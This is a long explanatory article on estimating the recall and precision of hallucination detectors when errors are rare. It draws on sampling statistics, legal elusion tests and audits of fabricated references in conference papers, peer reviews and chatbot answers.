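Readers who check only flagged outputs can't calculate recall, because they don't know how many hallucinations the detector missed. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 outputs and readers confirm 10 hallucinations among those 100. Its recall is 100% if the other 9,900 outputs contain no hallucinations, but 1% if they contain 990.

### What a clean sample rules out

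Suppose people also read 300 unflagged outputs, drawn at random, and find no hallucinations. If a share p of the unflagged outputs are hallucinations, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient had an adverse event. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives −np ≈ ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore

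p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 patients. (The upper end of the Wilson interval is higher, at about 3.8/n, because that interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

If 300 labeled outputs contain no hallucinations, up to 1% of the 9,900 unflagged outputs could still be hallucinations. That would be 99 misses, so recall could be as low as 10/(10 + 99), or 9%.

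| Clean labels | Upper limit on the share missed | Misses among 9,900 outputs | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 297 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 99 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 50% |

The estimates in the last row are slightly pessimistic because 3,000 labels cover almost a third of the unflagged outputs. An exact calculation gives a limit of 8 misses and a lowest recall of 56%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the evaluator would have to rule out as few as two misses, which takes about 7,700 clean labels.

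The same labels also limit the prevalence. With 10 confirmed hallucinations and between 0 and 99 misses, it lies between 0.1% and about 1.1%.

Finding no hallucinations in a sample of 300 gives little evidence of whether recall is good or mediocre. If the detector had missed 10 hallucinations, for a recall of 50%, a sample of this size would still contain none of them 74% of the time. Finding one would raise the estimated number of misses from 0 to 33 and cut estimated recall from 100% to 23%. That one might also be a labeling mistake, since readers' false alarms can easily outnumber real hallucinations when errors are this rare.

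Estimating recall, rather than setting a lower limit, takes far more labels. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that for a random sample of all outputs the number needed is roughly

labels = recall × (1 − recall) / (prevalence × standard error²)

Estimating a recall of 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points requires about 100 hallucinations. At a prevalence of 0.2%, one output in 500 is a hallucination, so finding 100 requires about 50,000 labels.

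### Checking the discard pile in legal review

Lawyers have the same problem when they must hand over relevant documents to the other side in a lawsuit. Search terms or ranking software select documents for people to read, and lawyers call the discarded documents the null set. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron on documents about a train accident. Lawyers and paralegals searched for documents on 51 topics until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Their average precision was 79%, but their average recall was only 20%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall.

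The usual check is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example. Reviewers have found 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 others. They sample 1,078 of the discarded documents and find three relevant ones, so the elusion rate is probably between 0.06% and 0.81%. That means 60 to 810 missed documents and a recall of 83% to 99%.

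The same elusion rates would be much less informative for the hallucination detector. They would mean 6 to 80 misses among its 9,900 unflagged outputs. With only 10 confirmed hallucinations, recall could be anywhere from 11% to 63%. The legal test gives a useful answer because the uncertainty in the number of missed documents is small compared with the 4,000 found.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion test can still make recall look too high if the sample leaves out documents that people have already read, because reviewers may have wrongly dismissed some of them. Grossman and Cormack therefore distinguish the recall of the search from the recall of the whole process. If software selects 70% of the relevant documents and reviewers recognize 70% of those, the process finds only 49%. Checking for the same mistakes with a hallucination detector means rereading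 some of the 90 alarms that readers dismissed.

In current practice, elusion tests differ in which documents they sample. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case over a wearable fan in which the test covered both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had rejected. Relativity's review software can test unread, low-ranked documents alone, but its *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends sampling all documents by default. Near the end of a review, sampling all documents takes about as much effort as the narrower test, because people have already labeled most of the high-ranked documents in the sample.

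Repeating the test until it succeeds also makes the result misleading. Suppose an evaluator lowers the detector's threshold and draws a fresh sample of 300 unflagged outputs each time, but 1% of the unflagged outputs are still hallucinations. Each sample has a 5% chance of containing no hallucinations, so the chance that at least one of five samples contains none is 23%. In legal review, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most rules for deciding when to stop a common type of software-guided review lack valid statistical guarantees, and they derived rules that have them.

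### Sampling by score band

A random sample spends most of its labels on outputs that the detector considers safe. Stratified sampling instead divides the unflagged outputs into bands by score and draws a random sample from each. If band b contains N_b outputs, and readers label n_b of them and find m_b hallucinations, then

estimated misses = Σ N_b × m_b / n_b

estimated recall = confirmed / (confirmed + estimated misses)

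Suppose that readers label 200 of the 900 outputs in one band. Each output has a 200/900 chance of entering the sample, and if it does, it stands for 900/200 outputs. The two fractions multiply to 1, so each missed hallucination adds exactly one to the estimate on average, whatever its score. This holds even if the scores are useless. A poor detector makes the estimate less precise, but it can't bias the estimated number of misses. (Recall is a ratio, so its estimate has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.)

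For example, suppose the detector missed 10 hallucinations, 8 at ranks 101 to 1,000 and 2 among the 9,000 outputs below. The table compares three ways to allocate 500 labels among the unflagged outputs. All three give an estimate of 10 on average, and the standard deviation shows how far a single estimate typically lies from 10. The last column instead assumes that the scores are useless and the 10 misses are spread evenly over all 9,900 unflagged outputs.

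| Design | Labels at ranks 101–1,000 | Labels at ranks 1,001–10,000 | Misses that one find represents | Standard deviation | With useless scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45 | 455 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Moderate | 200 | 300 | 4.5 in the upper band, 30 in the lower | 9 | 16 |
| Top-heavy | 450 | 50 | 2 in the upper band, 180 in the lower | 19 | 40 |

A random sample would need about 1,030 labels to match the moderate design. The top-heavy design is worse than random sampling even with informative scores, and the problem would usually not show in its results. About 99% of the time, readers would find neither of the two low-scoring hallucinations and would estimate roughly 8 misses and a recall of 56%. The other 1% of the time, they would find one, which would count as 180 misses and lower the estimated recall to 5%.

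The standard error calculated from a typical sample would not reveal this risk, because a band with no observed hallucinations appears to have no variation. The rule of three does reveal it, giving an upper limit of 540 misses in the lower band after 50 clean labels and 90 after 300.

Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, give the best division of labels among bands. The number for each band should be proportional to

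N_b × √(p_b × (1 − p_b))

where p_b is the share of errors in the band. In the example, this gives 193 and 307 labels, close to the moderate design. The lower band gets more labels because it is ten times as large, even though errors are much rarer there. Since nobody knows p_b in advance, Kumar and Raj label a few items in every band and use the results to divide the rest. In their own tests, which estimated classifiers' accuracy, stratified sampling cut the variance by more than 65% in several cases.

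Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose that social media companies use stratified sampling. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue for reporting precision and recall. A company can estimate precision by labeling a random sample of the posts it removed. To estimate recall, it must also estimate how many violations remain visible. Estimating a violation rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value takes 9,508 randomly sampled, labeled posts, and estimating a rate of 0.1% equally closely takes 95,941.

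Wei and colleagues tested designs that need fewer labels on 1.7 million comments from news sites. A simple keyword filter had an accuracy of nearly 95% but found only 33% of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it did not flag were toxic. To estimate that 4.1%, stratified sampling, which grouped comments into bands by a separate language model's scores, needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. Bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than bands of equal score width, and using too many bands wasted labels on the preliminary round. Wei and colleagues also added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless comment to each band's preliminary count, so that a band with no toxic comments in that round would still receive labels.

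In a second test, on six Reddit forums, they labeled 50 comments in each of eight bands per forum. They estimated that stratified sampling would save 15% to 42% of the labels, even though their scoring model was trained on a different forum. But their confidence intervals for Reddit are much too narrow. For the legal advice forum, they report that 1.5% of visible comments were personal attacks, with an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. That is a relative margin of error of about ±17% from 400 labels, but by their own calculation, even ±20% would take 5,027 labels. A rate of 1.5% means six attacks in 400 comments, for which the Wilson interval is about 0.7% to 3.2%. They put the forum's moderation recall at no more than 84%, assuming that every removed comment was an attack. With the wider interval, that upper limit could be anywhere from 70% to 92%.

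### Drawing suspicious outputs more often

Importance sampling uses the scores without dividing outputs into bands. Each output i has its own chance q_i of selection at every draw, higher for suspicious outputs. After n draws,

estimated misses = (1/n) × Σ y_i / q_i

where y_i is 1 for an unflagged hallucination and 0 for anything else. At each draw, a missed hallucination has a chance q_i of adding 1/q_i to the sum, which averages to 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any scores, as long as every unflagged output has some chance of selection.

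For unflagged items, the best chance of drawing each one is proportional to the square root of its probability of being an error. If one output is 100 times as likely as another to be a hallucination, the evaluator should draw it only 10 times as often. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule for image classifiers. Because a classifier's scores are often poor estimates of probability, the method first labels 10 images, uses the results to convert scores into probabilities, and then uses those probabilities to draw a larger batch. It repeats these steps, doubling the batch each time.

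They tested the method on 1,000 image categories, each making up about 0.1% of the images. It estimated F1, which combines precision and recall, with as few as a tenth of the labels that competing methods needed. With 100 labels, the estimate had a variance of 0.005, or a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so a typical 95% interval would still span about 28 points. Labeling only the top-ranked images did poorly when there were few labels because it found none of the classifier's misses. It also consistently overestimated F1 on the smaller of their two ImageNet test sets.

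Poms and colleagues also limited their sampling to the highest-scoring images, in a range that grew with each batch, and accepted a slight bias in return for much less variation. This makes sense for estimating F1 if nearly all errors rank fairly high. It is a poor choice for estimating how many hallucinations the detector misses, because it excludes those the detector rated as safest.

Marchant and Rubinstein likewise update the chances after each batch. Their model also assumes that items with similar scores have similar error rates, so each label improves the estimates for neighboring score bands. They tested their method on seven pools with 2,000 labels each and repeated every test 1,000 times. In one pool, the task was to find listings of the same product in two online stores, and only about 1 in 1,000 pairs matched. There, random sampling and stratified sampling with labels in proportion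 to band size both had at least ten times the squared error of the importance sampling methods. Their method was best or tied for best on six of the seven pools. Where positive cases were common, simple random sampling did about as well.

Extreme weights are as much a risk here as in the top-heavy design. A detector might give one confident fabrication a very low score, and if the sample happens to include it, that one error could count for more than all the others found combined. Marchant and Rubinstein describe a modification, intended for reusing labels, that also limits this problem. The evaluator mixes the chosen sampling probabilities with equal probabilities for all outputs. With a half-and-half mixture, no error found can count for more than twice what it would in a random sample. In the example with 500 labels, that limit is about 40 misses. It also helps to have a second person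 read any output that dominates the estimate, and to report the estimate without that output.

### Combining the two methods

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two designs. They divide the items into groups, give each group labels in proportion to its size, and draw suspicious items more often within each group. The estimate of the overall error rate is

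Σ w_j × (1/n_j) × Σ z_i × p_i / q_i

where w_j is group j's share of all items, n_j is its number of labels, z_i is 1 for an error, and p_i and q_i are item i's chances under equal and unequal sampling within the group. Fixing the number of labels per group prevents the sample from neglecting a large but apparently safe group.

The table shows how many times smaller the squared error was than with random sampling. The private dataset has 342,035 cases.

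| Task | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Private dataset | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Private dataset | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.5% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

On the private dataset, 500 labels gave as precise an estimate as about 3,200 random ones. The standard error would be about 0.12 percentage points instead of 0.30, which is still more than a quarter of the error rate. On the cancer data, misleading scores made importance sampling slightly worse than random sampling, and the groups corrected for this. The combination is not always the best method. On another set of digits, with 80 labels, importance sampling alone reduced the squared error 3.4-fold, compared with 2.2-fold for the combination. An adaptive version of importance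 sampling also outperformed the combination on MNIST. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro selected their main results from a larger set of configurations, so an evaluator who has to choose a configuration without labels may gain less.

None of these experiments tested hallucination detectors. The savings depend on whether missed errors tend to score just below the threshold or far below it. A detector that relies on a model's uncertainty may give very low scores to fabrications that the model repeats consistently, in which case sampling by score would help little.

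### Dividing 500 labels

The best way to use a small number of labels depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the evaluator can label 500 outputs in total and can run detectors on as many pools of 10,000 outputs as needed.

An evaluator can rank two detectors by errors caught at the same alarm rate without labeling the outputs that neither flagged, because the ranking requires only relative recall. Outputs that both flagged don't need labels either, because they add equally to both detectors' counts, as they do when comparing top-20 lists. If each detector flags 100 outputs per pool and both flag 40 of the same outputs, only 120 need labels, and the budget covers four pools.

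If the goal is to estimate one detector's precision, all 500 labels should again go to flagged outputs. Each pool provides only 100 alarms, so the labels cover five pools. If 10% of the alarms are correct, using five pools instead of one narrows the interval for precision from 6–17% to 8–13%.

To estimate how many errors a detector misses, an evaluator has to use most of the labels on unflagged outputs. Calculating recall also requires the number of confirmed hallucinations among the alarms, so a sensible division is 100 labels for the alarms in one pool and 400 for the rest. If the 400 are chosen at random and none is a hallucination, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 74 misses, which would make recall as low as 12%. If the evaluator instead uses 160 of the 400 at ranks 101 to 1,000 and 240 at lower ranks, the standard deviation of the estimate in the earlier example is still about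 10 misses, as large as the true number. These 500 labels would very probably be enough to identify a detector that misses 100 hallucinations, but not to distinguish 5 misses from 20.

The court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018) divided a larger budget in a similar way. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, an expert had to read 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. The documents were mixed, and the expert did not know which were which. For a detector, the three groups correspond to confirmed alarms, dismissed alarms and unflagged outputs, with two-thirds of the labels going to the unflagged outputs.

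Evaluators who record each labeled output's chance of selection can reuse the labels to test other detectors later. Poms and colleagues used labels chosen for one image classifier to evaluate two others, and the squared error of their estimates was at most twice what it would have been with labels chosen for those classifiers. A plain top-20 list can't be reused this way to estimate recall, because outputs below rank 20 had no chance of selection.

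## Detectors used on real citations, reviews and conversations

Measuring a detector's recall without sampling requires people to read every text the detector checks. *HalluPeer*, the benchmark of scientific peer reviews mentioned earlier, includes one of the few tests of this kind on ordinary text. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and compared each with the paper it discussed, without seeing any detector's output.

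A claim counted as a hallucination if the reviewed paper contradicted it or did not support it, for example a complaint that the paper lacks a comparison it contains. Opinions did not count. This definition of hallucination is broader than usual because it covers the reviewers' own mistakes. The experts found hallucinations in 20 reviews, a prevalence of 1.7% (95% interval 1.1% to 2.6%).

| Detector | Hallucinations found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 1,141 | Reviews flagged | Precision |
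|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 272 | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 280 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 356 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 396 | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 388 | 402 | 3.5% |

The fine-tuned detectors were trained on reviews from another conference, ICLR 2024, into which a language model had inserted errors. On a constructed test in which about half of the NeurIPS reviews contained inserted errors, the larger detector had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 13%. At a prevalence of 1.7%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 10%. The measured precision was 7%, so the lower prevalence explains most of the fall from 87%.

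The rest of the fall came from a higher false-positive rate, which was 22% on the real reviews. The constructed test used only reviews whose main points agreed with the conference's summary of the discussion, so its correct reviews may have been unusually easy to recognize as correct. Real reviewers also quote exaggerated claims from the papers they criticize, and the detector sometimes flagged those claims as the reviewer's errors.

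A second inspection gave a similar precision. The researchers ran their detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and had two experts divide 200 consecutive flags between them. After discussing the likely and doubtful cases with a senior colleague, the experts confirmed 11 flags as hallucinations, or 5.5%, with an interval of 3% to 10%. Only one expert initially read each flag, so any hallucination that expert confidently dismissed would not have been discussed.

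A detector that finds 20 of 20 hallucinations may still have imperfect recall, since the 95% interval extends down to 83% or 84%, depending on the method. For Claude's 17 of 20, the interval is 64% to 95%. The two detectors disagreed on only three hallucinations, and if they were equally good, all three would favor the same detector a quarter of the time. The difference in false alarms, 252 against 3, is far too large to be due to chance.

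Both recall figures also depend on the experts having found every hallucination. If five of the fine-tuned detector's supposed false alarms were hallucinations that both the experts and Claude had missed, Claude's recall would be 17 out of 25, or 68%.

Claude's false-positive rate of 0.3% is also specific to this task. The same model wrongly flagged 15.4% of the correct references in *HALLMARK*, where it had to rely on memory. Checking a review against the paper it discusses is probably easier than remembering whether an obscure paper exists.

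### Reference checks at conferences

References suit automated screening because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models for citations and found that the models invented between 14% and 95% of them. In a survey for the same study, 77% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly.

Shmatko, Adam and colleagues describe the best-known case in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. GPTZero, which sells detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Its program flags any reference it can't find online, and a staff member checks each flag. A reference counted as hallucinated if its errors looked typical of a language model, such as invented authors or a title blended from several real ones. Spelling mistakes and dead links did not count.

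GPTZero published 100 confirmed cases. Its report gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyzed the full list, counts 53, or 1.1% of the papers scanned. GPTZero says that its program catches 99 of every 100 flawed references and that its false-positive rate is "higher", but it gives no figure for that rate. Without the total number of flags, nobody outside the company can calculate the program's precision.

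The NeurIPS board responded that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). For instance, an author might have asked a language model only to format a half-remembered citation. One team whose paper was listed later supplied the reference it had meant to cite, which had a different title and mostly different coauthors.

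ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, used a detector to decide which submissions to reject. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* describes software that extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several databases and on the web. The organizers report a "significant false positive rate". For example, the software flagged real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English.

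Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, therefore checked the flags first, and the program chairs checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. The organizers rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

ICLR does not say how many papers the software flagged or how many the conference rejected for hallucinated references. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review for procedural and content violations of all kinds, so at most 4% of submissions were rejected this way for hallucinated references. Earlier, GPTZero had scanned 300 ICLR submissions and reported 50 confirmed cases, apparently one per paper. At that rate (17%), more than 3,000 submissions would contain hallucinated references, but the 300 were probably not typical, and GPTZero itself predicted only hundreds.

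*Is This the Real Life?* (Stringhini and Blackburn, 2026) reports that USENIX Security 2026 rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions (1.8%) in its first round because of nonexistent references. The organizers of ACL 2026, a language processing conference, found such references in over 100 papers they had already accepted. They rejected these papers after human experts reviewed every flag, according to the ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References.

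None of these conferences has published its software's precision or recall.

### How often the flags are right

Several independent audits report how many flags a manual check confirmed. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. The study's software extracted 741,656 references and selected those that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, a preprint archive. It compared their titles with those in four databases and flagged a reference if no database title was at least 90% similar.

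This gave 4,104 flagged references in 2,950 papers. Sakai and colleagues checked each paper's flagged references until they confirmed that one was hallucinated or had checked them all. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such paper, or found only a similar paper and the reference got at least two of its details wrong. They confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 papers, or 10% of those flagged.

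The table shows how precision changes down a ranking of the papers by number of flags. Recall is measured only against the 295 confirmed papers.

| Papers read | Number of papers | Confirmed | Precision | Share of the 295 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more flags | 77 | 59 | 77% | 20% |
| 3 or more | 168 | 96 | 57% | 33% |
| 2 or more | 694 | 172 | 25% | 58% |
| All flagged papers | 2,950 | 295 | 10% | 100% |

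The software would have looked reliable to anyone who checked only the 77 top-ranked papers, but most affected papers ranked lower. Precision was only 5.5% among papers with a single flag, yet these included 123 of the 295 affected papers. Papers with more flags are more likely to be affected because hallucinated references often occur in groups, whereas the software rarely misreads several references in one paper.

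Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, audited 113,588 references in computing education research. One filter selected references whose listed authors did not match the publisher's records. They removed references that the software had linked to the wrong work and checked the remaining 828 by hand. In 229 of these, the publisher's data were wrong and the printed reference was right. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 cited committee reports, which people cite in many forms.

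Of the remaining suspicious references, 225 had errors in the author list, most often missing names. Denny and colleagues added 239 references whose titles a search service could not find, and checked all 464 more closely. They confirmed that 30 of these (6.5%), spread across 14 papers, were hallucinated. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained details that were provably false.

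A faulty checker can be wrong about every citation it flags. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) re-examined an earlier version of the same study, which reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found. None of the 939 citations behind that figure was fabricated. The software had copied extra characters into the papers' permanent identifiers, so its searches failed, and it had extracted no references from 16 of the surveys.

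İlter then read the references from the papers' source files and treated a failed search as a reason to look further. This version found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first version had found none of them, so its precision and recall were both zero. Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automated comparison of authors caught only two of those nine.

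Stringhini and Blackburn, who wrote a similar checker and used it as conference organizers, describe other causes of false alarms. Software may split the author list from the title in the wrong place, or a database may omit a subtitle. No database covers everything, and coverage is particularly poor for fields such as law. One database they used was offline on the day of a submission deadline.

High precision is possible even when false references are extremely rare. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, using software with a precision of 91%. If the 4,046 include the false alarms, the software wrongly flagged only about one correct reference in 270,000. The software counted a reference as fabricated only if no database contained it. This strict rule may miss fabrications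 that borrow a real title.

### Shares of papers and shares of references

Headlines usually give the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference, which is much larger than the share of references that are hallucinated. If each reference had an independent chance r of being hallucinated, and every paper had m references, then

share of papers affected = 1 − (1 − r)^m

Papers in Sakai and colleagues' audit had 42 references on average. At that length, an r of 0.1% would affect about 4% of papers, and an r of 1% would affect about 34%.

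Hallucinated references cluster, so they affect fewer papers than the formula predicts. Eleven of İlter's 13 were in two papers. The 13 affected only three or four of the 50 papers, but would have affected 11 or 12 if they had been spread at random. At NeurIPS, the 100 published cases were in 53 papers, or 1.1% of papers. If NeurIPS papers also averaged 42 references, only about 0.05% of references were affected.

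Estimates for the same conference can still differ widely. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely hallucinated references in about 5% of NeurIPS 2025 papers, while GPTZero confirmed at least one in 1.1% of them. The study counted nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists, and its software searched the web again for references it could not find at first. GPTZero says it found hundreds of cases but published only 100, so its figure is best read as a minimum. The higher estimate depends more on how well the software distinguishes a false reference from one that is hard to find.

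The formula also applies to false alarms. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct references would raise at least one false alarm in 88% of papers with 42 correct references, so the share of papers flagged is a poor measure of how many papers have a problem.

### Conversations in which errors are common

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) studied a setting where hallucinations are not rare. They started with a million conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. They kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and removed unsafe content and requests for stories or code. They then grouped the remaining 25,600 conversations by subject and took the most typical ones from each group, in proportion to its size, for a total of 400.

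No detector influenced the selection. Three annotators labeled the first 200 conversations independently, and one of them labeled the rest. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations (41%). The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics and numbers.

The study's use of 2023 models and its broad definition of hallucination both raise the rate. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions. The definition covers arithmetic errors and answers that ignore the question, which account for about a third of the cases. It counts, for example, a general description of a drug in reply to a request for instructions on making it.

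Ren and colleagues tested six open-weight language models as detectors. The best, Qwen3-32B, had a precision of 63% and a recall of 65%. The test set had 251 hallucinations and 549 correct answers, so each figure is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. Ordinary precision and recall are therefore enough to judge these detectors, and methods for rare errors would add little. A random list of 20 answers would already contain about six hallucinations, and a detector that flagged only 1% of answers could find at most 3% of the hallucinations.

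The detector itself is not especially good, though. Its results imply a false-positive rate of 17%, so at a prevalence of 0.2% its precision would be under 1%.

Human disagreement limits how high the scores can go. When Ren and colleagues scored one annotator's labels against another's, the average F1 was 74%. The best detector's F1 against the final labels was 64%. Much of the detector's gap to 100% therefore reflects cases on which trained people also disagree.

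### Why the measured rates differ

| Study | Unit counted | Share with a hallucination | Who made the final decision | Did software choose what people read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Chatbot answers, 2023 | 31% | One to three annotators | No |
| *HalluPeer* | Peer reviews, 2024 | 1.7% | Two experts | No |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS papers, 2025 | about 5%, with two or more | Software | Not applicable |
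| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing papers, 2025 | 2.6% | Researchers | Yes |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS papers, 2025 | 1.1% | Company staff | Yes |
| İlter | References in 50 surveys | 0.14% | Researcher, for unresolved cases | Yes |
| Denny and colleagues | References, 2021–2026 | 0.03% | Researchers | Yes |
| CIDRAP | Biomedical references | 0.004% | Software | Not applicable |

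When software chose what people read, the confirmed rate is a lower bound, as Sakai and colleagues say of their own count. False alarms can also push the rate up if software made the final decision too.

The low rates for references describe finished papers, in which people chose most of the references and could correct the rest, so they do not show that language models have become reliable at citing. The models in *GhostCite* invented at least 14% of the citations they supplied. Invented citations may therefore be hundreds of times as common for a detector that checks a model's raw answers as for one that checks published papers.

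Hallucinated references are also becoming more common quickly. Sakai and colleagues found them in 0.28% of papers from 2024 and 2.6% of papers from 2025. Denny and colleagues confirmed three at the main conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Precision projected from last year's prevalence may therefore be too low, even if the detector has not changed.

### Recall first or precision first

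*HalluPeer* treats recall as the main measure of a detector when hallucinations are rare. Because a person or a stronger model will make the final decision, the false-positive rate matters only for how much people must read. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B did well by this standard, narrowing 1,161 reviews to 272 while keeping all 20 known hallucinations.

*HALLMARK* also assumes that a person will check each flag, but it prioritizes a low false-positive rate because reviewers' limited time restricts how many flags a conference can handle, and because each flag is an accusation against a named author. At realistic prevalences, most of these accusations would be false. The paper accepts that recall could matter more in some settings, depending on prevalence, the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error and the number of people available to check flags.

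Whether it is practical to put recall first depends largely on the number of outputs. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct references. An author who runs it on a paper with 42 references will see about two false alarms and can check them alone in ten minutes, at five minutes each. At 42 references per paper, ICLR's 19,525 submissions would contain about 820,000 references and produce about 41,000 false alarms. Checking each one once would take about 3,400 hours, and ICLR's procedure involved at least three people per flagged paper.

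Running the software costs little, about four cents per paper in one scan by Russinovich and colleagues. An author can therefore afford to run a sensitive checker before submitting, while a conference needs one that is stricter about what it flags.

Having a person confirm each flag greatly reduces false accusations but does not eliminate them. If a single reader wrongly confirmed 1% of the 41,000 false alarms, about 410 correct references would still count as hallucinated. Independent second readings and appeals are most valuable where the penalty is severe, as at ACL, where the affected papers lost their places and had to go through normal resubmission.

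People disagree about how severely to penalize hallucinated references. Stringhini and Blackburn consider any hallucinated reference to be scientific misconduct, whatever its origin. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties, because authors may have unknowingly copied a false reference from a search engine or a reference manager. They think a conference should first agree on preventive checks with authors, after which a flag would mainly be a request for a correction. False alarms do much less harm under that policy, so the conference could accept more of them.

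In some services, software acts on the flags without human review. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a production system that rewrites the text it flags. A false alarm in this system leads to an unnecessary rewrite rather than an accusation against someone, so high recall is a sensible aim if the rewriting usually leaves correct text correct.

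Someone who reads the 20 peer reviews flagged by Claude Opus 4.7 finds 17 hallucinations. To find the other three, they would have to read at least 252 more reviews from the fine-tuned detector's list, or 84 for each additional hallucination. The extra reading may be worthwhile if a false claim could cause a good paper to be rejected, but it is hardly worthwhile if the claim only misstates a minor detail.

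A second detector can sometimes reduce the conflict. In *HALLMARK*, the rule-based program bibtex-updater first classified the clear cases, and a language model with access to databases examined only the uncertain ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the combination had 99% recall and a 3.7% false-positive rate. These figures, like bibtex-updater's own, are probably optimistic.

The same approach could lose hallucinations in the peer reviews that the first stage had found. If Claude judged only the 272 reviews flagged by the fine-tuned detector and gave the same verdicts as before, it would confirm 17 of the 20 hallucinations and reject the other three. Screening first would reduce computing costs, but people would still have to read the reviews Claude rejected to keep all 20.
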